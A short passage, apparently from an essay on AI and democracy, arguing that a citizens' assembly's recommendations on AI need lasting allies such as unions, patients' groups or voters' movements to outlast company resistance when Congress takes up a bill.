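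An assembly's answer would still need people to press for it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for focusing on lotteries and deliberation instead of lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly disbands after it reports, while a trade union, a patients' group or a voters' movement can still be active when Congress takes up the bill. Companies could much more easily wait out an assembly without such allies.
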